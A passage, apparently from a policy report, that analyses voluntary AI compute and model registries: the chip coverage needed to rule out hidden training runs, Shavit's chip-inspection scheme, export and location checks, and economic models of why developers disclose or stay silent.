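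The required coverage also depends on the numerical precision and length of the training run. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* lists the H100's peak as 1,979 trillion operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic, about twice its 16-bit peak. Training in 8-bit arithmetic, again at 40% of peak, would take only about 16,000 chips to reach 10^26 FLOP. Training for 180 days instead of 90 would halve that to about 8,000 chips and raise the required coverage in mid-2026 to 99.97%.

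No outside estimate of the chip stock is accurate enough to show that a registry has reached such figures. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of estimated shipments, covers five chip designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) and leaves out smaller ones. In most of its 90% intervals, the upper bound is about twice the lower. A registry with 31 million H100-equivalents might be complete or might be missing several million, far more than the permitted gap of 32,000. Epoch AI also estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of them in the third quarter of 2026. Losing track of 1.6% of that quarter's shipments would use up the whole gap. The registry would need to count the chips themselves, starting at the factory.

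Finally, the formula assumes the worst case, in which one developer can pool all the unregistered chips. Suppose 1% of the mid-2026 stock, or 310,000 H100-equivalents, is unregistered. A company holding all of these chips could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in just over nine days. If 100 unconnected owners held 3,100 each, any one of them would need about two and a half years. Coverage below the required level therefore means that counting chips can't rule out a hidden run, not that one is likely.

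### Who owns the chips

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone owned about a quarter. A registry that all five companies joined would still have left out 29% of the world's AI compute, or about 5.8 million H100-equivalents. That is enough for 1.8 × 10^28 FLOP in 90 days, about 36 times the compute used to train Grok 4.

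This concentration also means that one large company can defeat the registry's purpose by staying out. Epoch AI estimates that Meta owned 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Even if every other owner had registered, Meta could have done an unregistered run of 7 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days. Much smaller owners matter too, since xAI's 2024 Memphis cluster alone had about three times the chips needed for a large training run.

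Nobody has a full list of the owners who would have to join. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, which allocates the estimated sales to companies, puts a significant minority of compute under "Other", a category for buyers other than the largest cloud companies, the leading AI developers and Chinese customers. The figures for China also exclude smuggled chips, which their owners presumably wouldn't register voluntarily.

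Registering developers would bring less coverage than registering owners. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers were using at the end of 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
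| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Together that is 6.1 million, or about 38% of the 16 million that Epoch AI roughly estimates were in operation at the time. Much of the rest runs recommendation systems, smaller developers' models and other companies' cloud services, but its owners could use it for training instead.

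OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute. If OpenAI registers the chips it rents and Microsoft registers the same chips as their owner, the registry counts them twice. Double-counting 32,000 chips could hide another 32,000 that are unregistered. Each entry therefore needs a chip identifier and separate fields for the owner and the user.

### Undeclared runs on registered chips

The formula covers only unregistered chips, but an owner could also register every chip and then use some for a run it doesn't declare. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a scheme for detecting such runs. (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022.) The scheme is meant for governments, either to oversee their own companies or to check each other's compliance with a treaty.

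His scheme begins with a directory of who owns each chip. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories could make the chips that efficient AI training requires, which are 14 nanometres or smaller. Inspectors would monitor these factories and follow the chips through packaging to their first owner. If any went missing on the way, the last holder would be responsible. Owners would then report every resale or loss.

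Each chip would also keep a log. A large model is spread over many chips, each with part of its weights in memory. At random moments, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) would copy that part to the owner's storage and record a hash of the copy where the owner can't change it. The timing has to be random because an owner who knew when a copy was due could swap in harmless weights beforehand.

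Inspectors would then choose chips at random from the directory and visit them or have them sent to a neutral site. They would check the serial number, look for signs of tampering and read the logged hashes. For each hash, the owner would have to produce a record of the training that produced the hashed weights, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. The two sides would test this record by repeating short stretches of the training on a computer they both trust, so the inspectors would never see the owner's data. This step is the least developed part of the scheme. Researchers had already found ways to fake an earlier kind of training record, and Shavit leaves a secure method as an open problem.

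A single incriminating log is enough to expose an undeclared run, so inspectors only have to check a sample of registered chips. Suppose 1% of those chips took part in such a run and each holds a log of it. The probability that s random inspections all miss these chips is 0.99^s, which drops below 5% at s = 299, so 299 inspections find at least one of them with 95% probability. The required number is practically the same whether the registry lists 100,000 chips or 30 million.

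Shavit's formula also allows for the run's duration and for chips that happened not to save a copy. With M as the number of days between rounds of inspection, the number of chips to inspect in each round is

s ≥ (M / T) · ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q·w)

Here p is the desired probability of detection, and q is the share of the owner's chips that took part. If the owner has C chips, q = H / (86,400·a·T·C), which is the earlier fraction with the owner's chips in place of the world's. The probability that a participating chip saved at least one copy during the period is w. With an average of f copies a day, w = 1 − e^(−f·M). One copy every ten days and monthly inspections give w = 95%, which raises the 299 in the simple case to 314. The factor M / T is included because inspectors get several chances to catch a long run.

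Copies from early in a run don't prove that it broke the limit, because the owner might have stopped before reaching it. Shavit therefore guarantees detection only for runs of at least 2H. Using fewer chips for longer barely helps the owner, since inspectors then have more chances to find each chip. He estimates that it raises the probability of escaping detection by less than 5%.

His own figures show how many inspections a year would give a 90% chance of detecting a run. He assumes that the run lasts a year and that every chip runs at the H100's peak 16-bit speed. The Chinchilla rows are projections of future models.

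| Run | FLOP | Owner has 1,000 chips | 100,000 chips | 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 243 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| PaLM | 2.6 × 10^24 | 29 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| Chinchilla-280B | 9.9 × 10^24 | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |
| Chinchilla-1T | 1.3 × 10^26 | too few chips for the run | 60 | 6,020 |
| Chinchilla-10T | 1.3 × 10^28 | too few chips for the run | too few chips for the run | 58 |

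Small runs are impractical to detect this way. Finding a run the size of GPT-3 among 10 million chips would mean inspecting about a quarter of them every year. Large runs require far fewer inspections. Scaling the fourth row up to 31 million chips gives about 19,000 inspections a year, and Shavit assumes that one inspector can check at least 1,000 chips a year, so about 19 inspectors would be enough. By comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency had about 280 inspectors in 2021. These estimates are also too high because they assume that chips run at full peak speed. At 40% of peak, a run would need more chips and so be easier to find. Inspecting registered chips therefore looks practical, at least for the largest runs, if nearly all chips are registered.

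### Chips the owner holds back

Shavit's guarantee holds only for chips whose owners let inspectors monitor them. He accepts this limit because AI chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, which firmware currently can't reliably distinguish from training. He also wants to spare schools and small research groups the cost of compliance. Some chips therefore stay outside the scheme, and inspecting the others gives no information about them. If an owner did its secret run entirely on exempt chips, neither the 299 inspections nor any larger number of them would detect it.

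Inspectors also cannot treat the monitored chips as a representative sample of the whole fleet, because the owner decides which chips to open to them. An owner hiding an unregistered training run would keep back the chips it was using for that run.

Shavit's answer is to put pressure on owners to open a larger share over time. Rearranging the coverage formula shows what each increase would achieve. With 31 million H100-equivalents in the world, the largest run that could fit on the unmonitored chips in 90 days is:

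| Share of chips monitored | Largest possible hidden run (FLOP) | Compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.8 × 10^28 | about 100 times |
| 90% | 9.6 × 10^27 | about 20 times |
| 99% | 9.6 × 10^26 | about twice |
| 99.9% | 9.6 × 10^25 | about a fifth |

A scheme that covers 90% of chips rules out only training runs far larger than any that a developer is known to have done. Most of the practical value comes from coverage above 99%. Exempting even 1% of chips would leave enough to hide a training run the size of Grok 4's. Shavit suggests restricting how exempt chips connect to each other so that nobody can combine them for a large run. Inspectors would then also need a way to check those connections, which he leaves for later work.

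Older chips pose a similar problem. In 2023, Shavit warned that companies had already bought hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features, and that governments might never locate some of them. Runs small enough to fit on the missing chips could not be reliably detected. If 3% of the mid-2026 stock could never be found, this would include 90-day runs of up to about 3 × 10^27 FLOP. The missing chips would become a smaller share of the stock as it grew, but they could still do a run of that size for as long as they worked.

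### Runs spread over many sites

Large-scale training usually happens on specialised chips with very fast connections, because the chips have to exchange data constantly. An H100 can exchange 900 gigabytes a second with nearby chips, compared with 64 for a high-end gaming card. Shavit cites research suggesting that large-scale training over slow connections may be possible, but substantially slower and more expensive. His scheme still works if a developer splits a run across several data centres, as long as each uses chips from the directory.

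The loss of speed slightly lowers the coverage a registry needs. If chips at scattered sites spend half their time waiting for data, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes 64,000 H100s instead of 32,000, and the required coverage in mid-2026 falls from 99.90% to 99.79%. But distributed training also makes it realistic to pool unregistered chips, and this matters more. If a registry exempts clusters of fewer than 1,000 chips, then 65 unregistered clusters of 990 chips could do the run together, even at half speed.

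Owners could also collude. Say 100 companies have 100,000 registered chips each, and each lends 320 of them to a shared run. Only 0.32% of each company's chips are involved, so 299 inspections, enough to detect a 1% share with 95% probability, would detect the run at any one company only 62% of the time. Shavit proposes treating all owners as one and sampling from all the world's chips. In this example, about 940 inspections across the 10 million chips would restore the 95% probability. This would require an international inspector with access to every company, and Shavit thinks it feasible only for the largest runs.

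A developer could also get around the rules by mixing registered and unregistered chips. Using 16,000 of each would keep it under the 32,000 unregistered chips that the formula allows for a run of 10^26 FLOP. Inspectors would then have half as many registered chips to find, so they would need about 5,800 inspections among 31 million chips instead of 2,900. To safely rule out a run of a given size, a registry should set its coverage and number of inspections for a smaller run.

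If training over slow connections improves a lot, gaming cards may become usable for large runs. The relevant chips would then include hardware in millions of homes, which Shavit deliberately excludes from his proposal. He suggests that regulators could instead look for unusual data centres or monitor the high-capacity switches needed to connect so many cards.

### Raising coverage without each developer's consent

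Chip makers and cloud companies already have records that could fill much of a registry, whether or not developers sign up.

Chip makers' records are most complete at the moment of sale. The five designers in Epoch AI's database account for the large majority of AI compute, so their serial numbers would give a registry close to the actual count it needs. Chips are harder to trace after the sale. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how Nvidia sells some chips directly to users and others through server builders such as Dell and Super Micro, or through distributors who supply many small resellers around the world. A maker's records may therefore identify only the first buyer. Avellar and Grunewald rate tracing chips through export documents as low in effectiveness, though all their ratings are judgements, not test results. Even so, a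 list of serial numbers and first buyers would be a big improvement on not knowing how many chips are missing, because investigators would know which chips to look for and whom to ask first.

Cloud providers know more about how chips are used. Egan and Heim argued in 2023 that these providers should report on their large customers. Such reports would cover OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent chips from them. Avellar and Grunewald describe an audit in which the provider would calculate each customer's total FLOP from the hardware used and report it twice a year. If the provider couldn't measure the share of peak speed the hardware achieved, it could assume a standard value or estimate it from power use.

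A customer could avoid being reported by splitting its work over several providers. If each provider reports customers above 10^26 FLOP, someone who buys 9 × 10^25 from each of four providers appears in no report, despite using 3.6 × 10^26 in total. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want providers to share information, as banks do to detect fraud. Cloud reports also don't cover companies that train on their own chips, as Google and Meta mostly do. As of July 2026, US export rules didn't directly regulate access to chips through the cloud. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress, would let the government regulate such access where national security or foreign policy is at stake.

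Avellar and Grunewald also propose a central chip registry at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces export controls. It would hold serial numbers and owners for exported chips and, if other governments cooperate, for chips resold from one foreign country to another. BIS already has part of this information, because data centres with a standing authorisation to receive US chips must keep inventory logs and report twice a year.

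To check the entries, BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owners perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or trade office, where staff would verify them and send them back. The short deadline would make it hard to fetch a chip from another country in time. The sampling arithmetic is the same as for Shavit's inspections. If an owner has moved 1% of its registered chips elsewhere, 299 requests have a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

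The burden on owners looks small. In a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips that Avellar and Grunewald cite, a US supercomputing centre replaced about 0.45% a year because of faults. For an owner of 100,000 chips, 299 requests would cover 0.3% of them, and BIS could lend replacements while the chips were away. The government would have more work to do, since embassies would need secure storage and staff who can recognise a fake chip. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places with a high risk of smuggling, such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Returning a chip shows that the owner still has it, but not what the owner has computed with it, so revealing a training run would also require logs or cloud reports.

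Location checks over the internet could reach many more chips. A trusted server sends a message to a chip, which signs its reply with a unique built-in key, and the server measures the delay. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less means the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres of cable away. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5–12.5 million a year, which is small for an industry of this size. Developers have built a rough version for the H100.

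Nvidia is working on such a system, but its software is opt-in, so it has the same problem as a voluntary registry. Nvidia plans to introduce it on Blackwell chips, which *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* estimates made up about 50% of the world's peak computing power in mid-2026. Even if every Blackwell owner opted in, the software would miss about half the world's computing power until it was available on other chips. The method also can't locate chips in a warehouse or on a ship, because a chip must be installed and connected to reply. Owners can fake a chip's location by slowing its replies or routing them over unusually fast private lines, though a registry of each chip's expected location, together with more servers near high-risk countries, would make this harder.

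The Chip Security Act would require location checks for advanced AI chips that leave the United States. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill unanimously in March 2026. All of these methods depend partly on records that someone could falsify, so they work best when inspectors can compare several independent records.

Both this bill and the proposed BIS registry apply to exports, but *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (Understanding AI, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that over 70% of global AI compute is in the United States. Even a perfect record of exported chips would therefore cover less than 30% of the total, and it would omit the biggest US data centres, where a large training run would be easiest to do.

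## Why a developer would register or stay out

Chip makers and cloud companies could fill in much of a chip registry without asking developers. They can't do the same for a model's training data, test results or the model it was built from, because often only the developer knows these. A developer whose choice won't change what others do will enter this information if it gains more than it loses by doing so, however much the registry might be worth to the public.

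### What the developer gains

A developer might register to gain buyers' trust. Goldman (2026), in *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*, makes this case for Salesforce, where she is chief ethical and humane use officer. HAIP is the Hiroshima AI Process, which began in the G7 group of rich democracies. Through it, the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, publishes companies' voluntary answers to common questions about how they manage AI risks. HAIP isn't a registry of models, but a company deciding whether to report faces much the same choice. Salesforce sells AI agents to businesses, was among the first companies to report and helped write the second version of the questions, so it benefits if customers take these reports seriously.

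Liang and colleagues' experiment on Hugging Face provides more independent evidence. Downloads rose moderately after a Hugging Face employee wrote detailed model cards for poorly documented models. The models' developers didn't have to write the cards or reveal any secrets, so the experiment measured the benefit of documentation without its main drawbacks.

A developer that sells in many countries could also save work by preparing one report for all of them. Goldman calls fragmented rules a primary hurdle to responsible AI adoption, because countries define risk and transparency differently. *Bridging frameworks* (Ségerie and Salter, 2026), an article from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, compares the second version of the HAIP questions with the EU's AI Act and the code of practice for general-purpose models. CeSIA judged that 80% of the questions concern matters the EU rules cover, and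 that 58% of those align strongly or partially with the EU requirements. That is about 46% of all the questions, so a company that already complies with EU law would still need new material for many of its answers.

Ségerie and Salter say that a company can reuse its evidence, but filing a HAIP report doesn't fulfill its duties under EU law. For a company that has already done the EU paperwork, the overlap mainly reduces the work of filing a voluntary report rather than adding a benefit.

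Members may also influence the rules. Salesforce contributed to the second version of the HAIP framework. Goldman says this version takes a broader view of the AI value chain (all the companies between the chip and the final user), which presumably suits a company that builds products for businesses. But influence is a reason to register only if a developer can't get the same influence without joining, for example by commenting in a public consultation.

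Protection in court is the most speculative benefit. A dated entry could help a developer show that it had tested a model and disclosed a fault before selling it, but it could also help the other side show that the developer knew about the fault. Registration would protect developers more reliably if a law or contract gave those who registered a specific defence.

### What registering costs

Staff time is the most visible burden of registering, though probably not the largest. McKernon and colleagues designed their form around information that developers already have, and Liang and colleagues' cards took about 40 minutes each. A company-wide report takes longer to write, and small firms have fewer people to do it. In May 2026, the OECD presented the second version of HAIP as streamlined to help small and medium-sized companies take part. Legal review can take far longer than filling in the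 fields, because a lawyer has to consider how a competitor, journalist or plaintiff might use each answer.

Trade secrets matter more to the largest developers. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute and details of its data from the technical report, citing competition and safety. OpenAI had an interest in citing safety because it sounds better than commercial secrecy, but its admission about competition is credible because it doesn't particularly flatter the company.

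Registration also makes a developer easier to sue, which McKernon and colleagues present as an argument for registries. They point out that a company has to name an agent to receive court papers when it registers as a corporation, and that registration is often the first step towards legal action. An AI registry could also provide evidence. If an entry lists training data, a copyright owner can check whether the developer used her work. A false entry might also create liability of its own, which a developer would avoid by not registering.

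Finally, the entries could help governments write new rules. McKernon and colleagues want officials to use the registry to identify which models a law applies to and to design regulation for models with particular capabilities. A developer that expects those rules to be burdensome has a reason to stay out, while one that expects to comply more easily than its rivals may welcome them. Some developers may also register hoping to make a compulsory scheme seem unnecessary.

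### Why silence should look bad

According to a well-known argument in economics, buyers can penalize silence so heavily that almost every seller discloses. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates this with a box of apples. Buyers know that the box holds between zero and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may say nothing or something vague, but can't lie.

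If the label on a box of apples reads "at least six", buyers should conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven could have written "at least seven" and charged more. If there is no label, they should conclude that the box is empty, because even a seller with three apples would have gained by saying so. Since buyers assume the worst that the label allows, the seller does best by giving the exact number. Grossman shows that this works even when there is only one seller, who will never deal with the same buyer again. A unique product would therefore not protect a developer from suspicion.

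Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for a seller who holds several pieces of evidence and chooses which to show. Every seller can get the true value of its product by disclosing everything, so no seller will accept less. Since no price is below the true value, and buyers who reason correctly don't overpay on average, no price can be above it either, and a seller can't gain by hiding evidence.

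The argument holds only if disclosure costs nothing, buyers can verify what the seller discloses, buyers know when the seller is holding something back, and they draw the right conclusion from it. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of this literature, starts with the question of why sellers so often don't disclose voluntarily. The answer depends on which of these four conditions fails.

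### Five developers and a cost of 12

Suppose five developers have models of quality 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, measured by what a buyer would pay. Registering reveals a model's exact quality. Buyers value a silent developer at the average quality of all the silent ones, and everyone starts out silent. The table shows the decisions as each developer compares its value if registered, minus any cost of registering, with the current value of staying silent.

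| Cost of registering | Still silent | Value of a silent developer | Who registers next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | 30 | 40 and 50 |
| 0 | 10, 20, 30 | 20 | 30 |
| 0 | 10, 20 | 15 | 20 |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | nobody gains by registering |
| 12 | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | 30 | 50, which keeps 38 |
| 12 | 10, 20, 30, 40 | 25 | 40, which keeps 28 |
| 12 | 10, 20, 30 | 20 | nobody, since 30 would keep only 18 |

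When registering is free, every developer registers except possibly the one with the lowest quality, which is indifferent because buyers already know its quality. When registering costs 12, only the two best developers register. The developer of quality 30 stays out because buyers undervalue it by only 10, less than the cost of correcting them.

At the same cost, the registry could have two members or three, depending on whom buyers expect to register. If buyers already expected the developer of quality 30 to register, they would value an unregistered developer at 15. The developer of quality 30 would then register, because doing so would leave it with 18.

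Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2014), in *Coarse Grades*, solve a version with quality spread evenly from 0 to 1. If everyone below some quality x is silent, buyers value silence at x/2. With a registration cost of c, the developer exactly at x is indifferent when

x − c = x/2, so x = 2c

The share of developers that stays out is twice the cost of registering, measured as a fraction of the top quality. A cost of 10% therefore keeps out the bottom 20% of developers, and at 50% nobody registers.

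Both examples assume that registration costs every developer the same, which is doubtful for trade secrets. The most advanced developer probably has the most to lose by revealing its methods. Suppose registering costs the developer of quality 50 25, while the cost stays at 12 for the others. That developer would keep 25 by registering but can get 30 by staying silent, so it stays out. Staying silent therefore still yields 30, more than the 28 that the developer of quality 40 would keep by registering. Nobody registers, even though the cost has risen for only one of the five. A registry that wants broad membership may therefore have to address the leading developer's concerns about its secrets first.

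### Claims that buyers can't check

Grossman contrasts a count of oranges in a box, which anyone can verify, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer specialist in the world, which is too vague to verify. If buyers can't check registry entries, all five developers can claim a quality of 50, so an entry reveals nothing. Buyers will value each developer at the average of 30 whether or not it registers, so even a small cost of registering will keep everyone out.

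When buyers can't verify quality directly, Grossman suggests that sellers offer a warranty. A driver can't easily judge how well a car was built but can tell when it breaks down, so a seller of good cars can afford to promise repairs. A developer could promise to compensate customers if its model fails in some specified way. This works only for failures that customers can recognise, and it would be little help to an official who wants to know what data went into the model.

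Grossman's argument also relies on a law against lying. General fraud law, or audits of a sample of entries, could give a voluntary registry some of the same protection. Audits would make more work for honest members too, because they would have to keep evidence and answer questions.

### Not knowing what is missing

Milgrom's result assumes that buyers can check even the statement "I have reported everything I know", which he admits is extreme. In practice, a buyer often can't tell whether a developer is hiding a bad test result or never ran the test.

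When some developers have no test results, one with poor results can stay silent and be mistaken for them. Suppose there are ten developers, two at each of the five quality levels, and only one of each pair has test results. The five without results are worth 30 on average. If the tested developers of quality 10 and 20 join them in silence, the average of the seven falls only to about 26. Those two are therefore better off silent, even if registering is free, while the tested developers of quality 30 and above disclose. *Certification Design with Common Values* (2022) attributes this kind of market to the economist Dye (1985), who studied sellers that may or may not have information. It finds that a profit-seeking certifier would deliberately create such a market, with only some sellers informed.

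Buyers also have limited time. In another version of Milgrom's model, the salesman has N pieces of evidence, the buyer can take in only k, and the salesman shows the k most favourable. If a developer has run 20 safety tests and buyers will read about five results, they should expect to see the five best. Free-form reports encourage this because the developer chooses the topics as well as the answers. With common fields, every developer gets the same questions, and buyers can see which ones are left blank. A search page should probably show "not disclosed" beside an empty field, since readers won't notice a field that the page leaves out.

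### The experiment on silence

Even if registration were free and buyers could check every entry, they would still have to treat silence as bad news for developers to feel pressure to register. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) describes a laboratory game that tested whether people do this. A sender held private information and chose whether to disclose it, and a receiver then acted with or without it. Both also stated their beliefs, so the researchers could distinguish receivers who misjudged the silence from those who judged it correctly but acted badly.

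Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers weren't sceptical enough about what the senders withheld. The senders seem to have understood this, since they predicted receivers' actions accurately on average, and their predictions were strongly related to how much they withheld. Withholding information was therefore often a sensible response to trusting receivers, not a misunderstanding of the game.

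In the example of the five developers, such leniency keeps two of them out of a free registry. Suppose buyers value a silent developer's model halfway between the true average of the silent developers and 30, the average of all five. The developers of quality 40 and 50 register first, which lowers the true average to 20 and the buyers' valuation to 25. The developer of quality 30 then registers. The two remaining developers have a true average of 15, but buyers value their models at 22.5, so the developer of quality 20 has no reason to register. Buyers overpay for both silent models, paying more than twice the true value of the worse one.

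Jin and colleagues found the excess trust among receivers who didn't get repeated feedback. This is discouraging for AI registries, because a company may choose a new model only once or twice a year and may never find out what a developer didn't disclose. Large buyers with specialist staff could well be more sceptical than the participants in the experiment. A registry could also supply some of the missing feedback by publishing how models with blank fields performed in later audits.

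### Compute, data and incidents

Training compute should be among the easier things to register, because developers can easily calculate it and officials can check the figure against the number of parameters, tokens and chips. But the disclosure argument also assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as good news, and they don't agree about compute. A buyer might take a large figure as a sign of a capable model or an expensive one, while a regulator might take it as a reason to impose duties. A developer just above a legal reporting threshold has a reason to withhold the figure even if its model is excellent. Buyers therefore can't infer much from a missing figure, and pressure from them is unlikely to make developers report it.

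Disclosing data sources can bring lawsuits, and an outsider without access to the data can't confirm that a list of sources is complete. Even a developer with excellent data may therefore disclose nothing, so non-disclosure is only weak evidence of poor quality. User behaviour on Hugging Face also suggests little pressure to disclose. Longpre and colleagues found that models with undisclosed data had a much larger share of downloads in 2025 than in the years up to 2022. Users may have noticed the missing information and chosen those models anyway because they performed better, but non-disclosure didn't stop the models from becoming popular.

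The argument is least reliable for safety incidents. An outsider can often confirm a reported incident but can hardly rule out others. The absence of a report could mean that nothing happened, that the developer wasn't looking, or that it hid what it found. Honest reporting can also make a careful developer look dangerous. Suppose two developers each have 20 incidents, and one detects 18 while the other detects 2. If both report truthfully, the first appears nine times worse. To make incident counts comparable, each entry would at least have to describe how the developer monitors its models, a field that McKernon and colleagues propose.

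### What confidential entries do

A registry can make joining less risky by keeping entries confidential within government, as McKernon and colleagues propose. Competitors then can't read a developer's architecture or compute figure, which should matter most to the leading developers. But the officials who might write new rules can still read the entry, so confidentiality does little for a developer that stays out mainly for fear of regulation. A developer that registers also has to trust the government's computer security, because a single office would hold every registered developer's secrets.

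Confidentiality can lower the cost of joining, but it also removes part of the reason to join. Suppose it cuts the cost for the five developers from 12 to 3, but buyers can see only who is registered. If registration requires no minimum quality, the developer of quality 10 can join as easily as the one of quality 50, and buyers have no reason to pay either of them more. A good developer can't stand out by registering, so it would need other reasons to join, such as access to officials or a say in the rules.

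When only officials can see the full entry, a buyer learns only that the model is registered, and an investigator outside government has to ask an official to trace the model's parent. Independent researchers can't compare the fields to look for false figures, so the government would need its own staff to do this.

### Fewer fields and broader answers

A registry that asks for less can produce more information overall if it brings in enough extra members. Harbaugh and Rasmusen study product certifiers that publish only "pass" although they could publish an exact score. They show that a broad grade attracts middling firms, because buyers group them with better firms.

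In the five-developer example, suppose the registry stops publishing exact quality and instead gives a mark to any registered model with a verified quality of at least 20. Registering still costs 12, and the developers of quality 40 and 50 are already members. The developer of quality 30 now joins, because models with the mark would be worth 40 on average, leaving it 28 after the cost, compared with 20 if it stayed out. The developer of quality 20 then joins too, because the average would be 35, leaving it 23 rather than 15. Four developers are now registered instead of two, but the developer of quality 50 keeps only 23, down from 38.

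To avoid this loss, a registry can publish exact scores for high quality and a single broad grade for middling quality, which Harbaugh and Rasmusen call an "honors" scheme. If quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and certification costs 0.2, publishing exact scores for everyone keeps the bottom 40% out. Under the honors scheme, only the bottom 20% stay out, the next 20% share a pass grade, and the rest get exact scores. Buyers' average squared error in judging quality is then a quarter of what it is with exact scores for everyone. *Certification Design with Common Values* also finds that a regulator who wants the market to be well informed should choose a less precise signal, because more sellers then get certified.

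Real labels fit this pattern. Among environmental labels in OECD countries, Harbaugh and Rasmusen found that only 5 of 174 voluntary ones gave exact or finely divided grades, while all 5 compulsory ones did. In the United States, the voluntary Energy Star label shows only that a product meets a standard, but the compulsory EnergyGuide label gives its energy use and expected cost. Five compulsory labels are a small sample, and Harbaugh and Rasmusen note that governments may prefer to require labels where quality is easy to measure. Their model assumes that the certifier measures quality perfectly, so we can't rely on it for a registry that only collects unchecked statements.

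An AI entry that gives compute only as a band from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP would add almost nothing to Epoch AI's more confident outside estimates. That band covers a tenfold range, and the estimates, which may be off by a factor of three either way, cover a ninefold range. A band covering a factor of two would be much more useful to officials and would still hide the exact figure from rivals. Leaving out whole fields can also do more harm than it seems. Nobody can use the rule of six to check the compute figure without the token count, or trace the model's origins without the parent model.

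### Delayed publication

Delaying publication of entries also protects secrets, because secrets lose value as competitors catch up. If the value of a developer's secrets halves every six months, and exposing them accounts for its whole registration cost of 12, publishing the entry after a year reduces that cost to 3. But buyers have to wait for the information. If a model sells evenly over 18 months, the entry influences only the last third of its sales.

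Registering is then worthwhile only if a third of the difference between a developer's quality and the value of silence is more than 3, so the difference has to be more than 9. With immediate publication, it had to be more than 12. If all five developers start out silent, those of quality 30, 40 and 50 now end up registering, and the other two stay out. The delay cuts the cost by three-quarters but brings in only one more developer, because it also cuts the benefit by two-thirds.

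Delays in publishing entries matter much more to some users than to others. A historian of AI or a statistician measuring long-term growth in compute can wait a year. Someone choosing a model needs the entry sooner, because a newer version may have replaced the model by then. An official dealing with an incident needs the contact details at once. A registry could therefore publish the developer's name, the model's identifier and its parent model immediately, give officials the compute figure in confidence, and release that figure to the public later. The parent field is the hardest to delay, because other developers may build on a model within days of its release, and an investigator needs the link to trace derived models.

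## How each developer's decision depends on who has already joined

A registry with one member is worth little, even to that member, because few buyers will search it and it contains no rivals' entries for comparison. Part of the benefit of joining therefore depends on how many other developers have joined, so a whole field can stay out of a registry that every developer in it would join if the others did.

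### Critical mass among ten developers

Critical mass is the smallest number of members at which developers benefit from joining and from staying without outside help. Suppose joining costs each of ten developers 5 a year. A member gains 1 from its own entry and 1 for each other member, so in a registry of n members, each has a net gain of n − 5. The table shows what a developer gains or loses by joining.

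| Members already in | Only members can read the entries | The same, with a subsidy of 2 | Anyone can read the entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | −2 | −4 |
| 2 | −2 | 0 | −4 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | −4 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | −4 |
| 9 | 5 | 7 | −4 |

In the members-only registry, no developer joins alone, because a lone member loses 4. A group of four would also break up, since each member loses 1. The critical mass is five, where members break even. A sixth developer then gains 1 by joining, and a seventh gains 2. The rest follow until all ten have joined and each gains 5.

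A subsidy of 2 for every member lowers the critical mass to three, because three members break even and a fourth gains. The sponsor still has to get the first three to join at the same time, since a lone member loses 2 even with the subsidy. The sponsor can stop paying once five have joined. If it stops when there are only four members, each loses 1 and will leave.

A sponsor could instead pay only the early members. The first needs 4, the second 3, the third 2 and the fourth 1, so a total of 10 would start a registry worth 50 a year to its members. The sponsor could also promise to cover members' losses, and would pay nothing if all ten developers believed the promise and joined, because none would then make a loss.

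The model has two stable outcomes, one with no members and one with ten, and the costs and benefits don't determine which one a field reaches. *Notes for a history of the critical mass model* says that the economist Thomas Schelling's main finding from the 1970s about such situations was that they can have several stable outcomes.

A registry can reach critical mass without having the coverage its users need. Five small developers could keep a registry going indefinitely while customers send 90% of their requests to models from the other five, so a buyer would rarely find the model she was considering. A registry can also be useful before it reaches critical mass. A contact list of three developers helps an official who has to reach one of them on a Sunday, but each of the three loses 2 a year and will eventually leave.

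A registry that has only just reached critical mass is also fragile. If it needs five members and has exactly five, it collapses when one goes bankrupt, because the other four start to lose money. With ten members, it can lose five and survive.

### When anyone can read the registry

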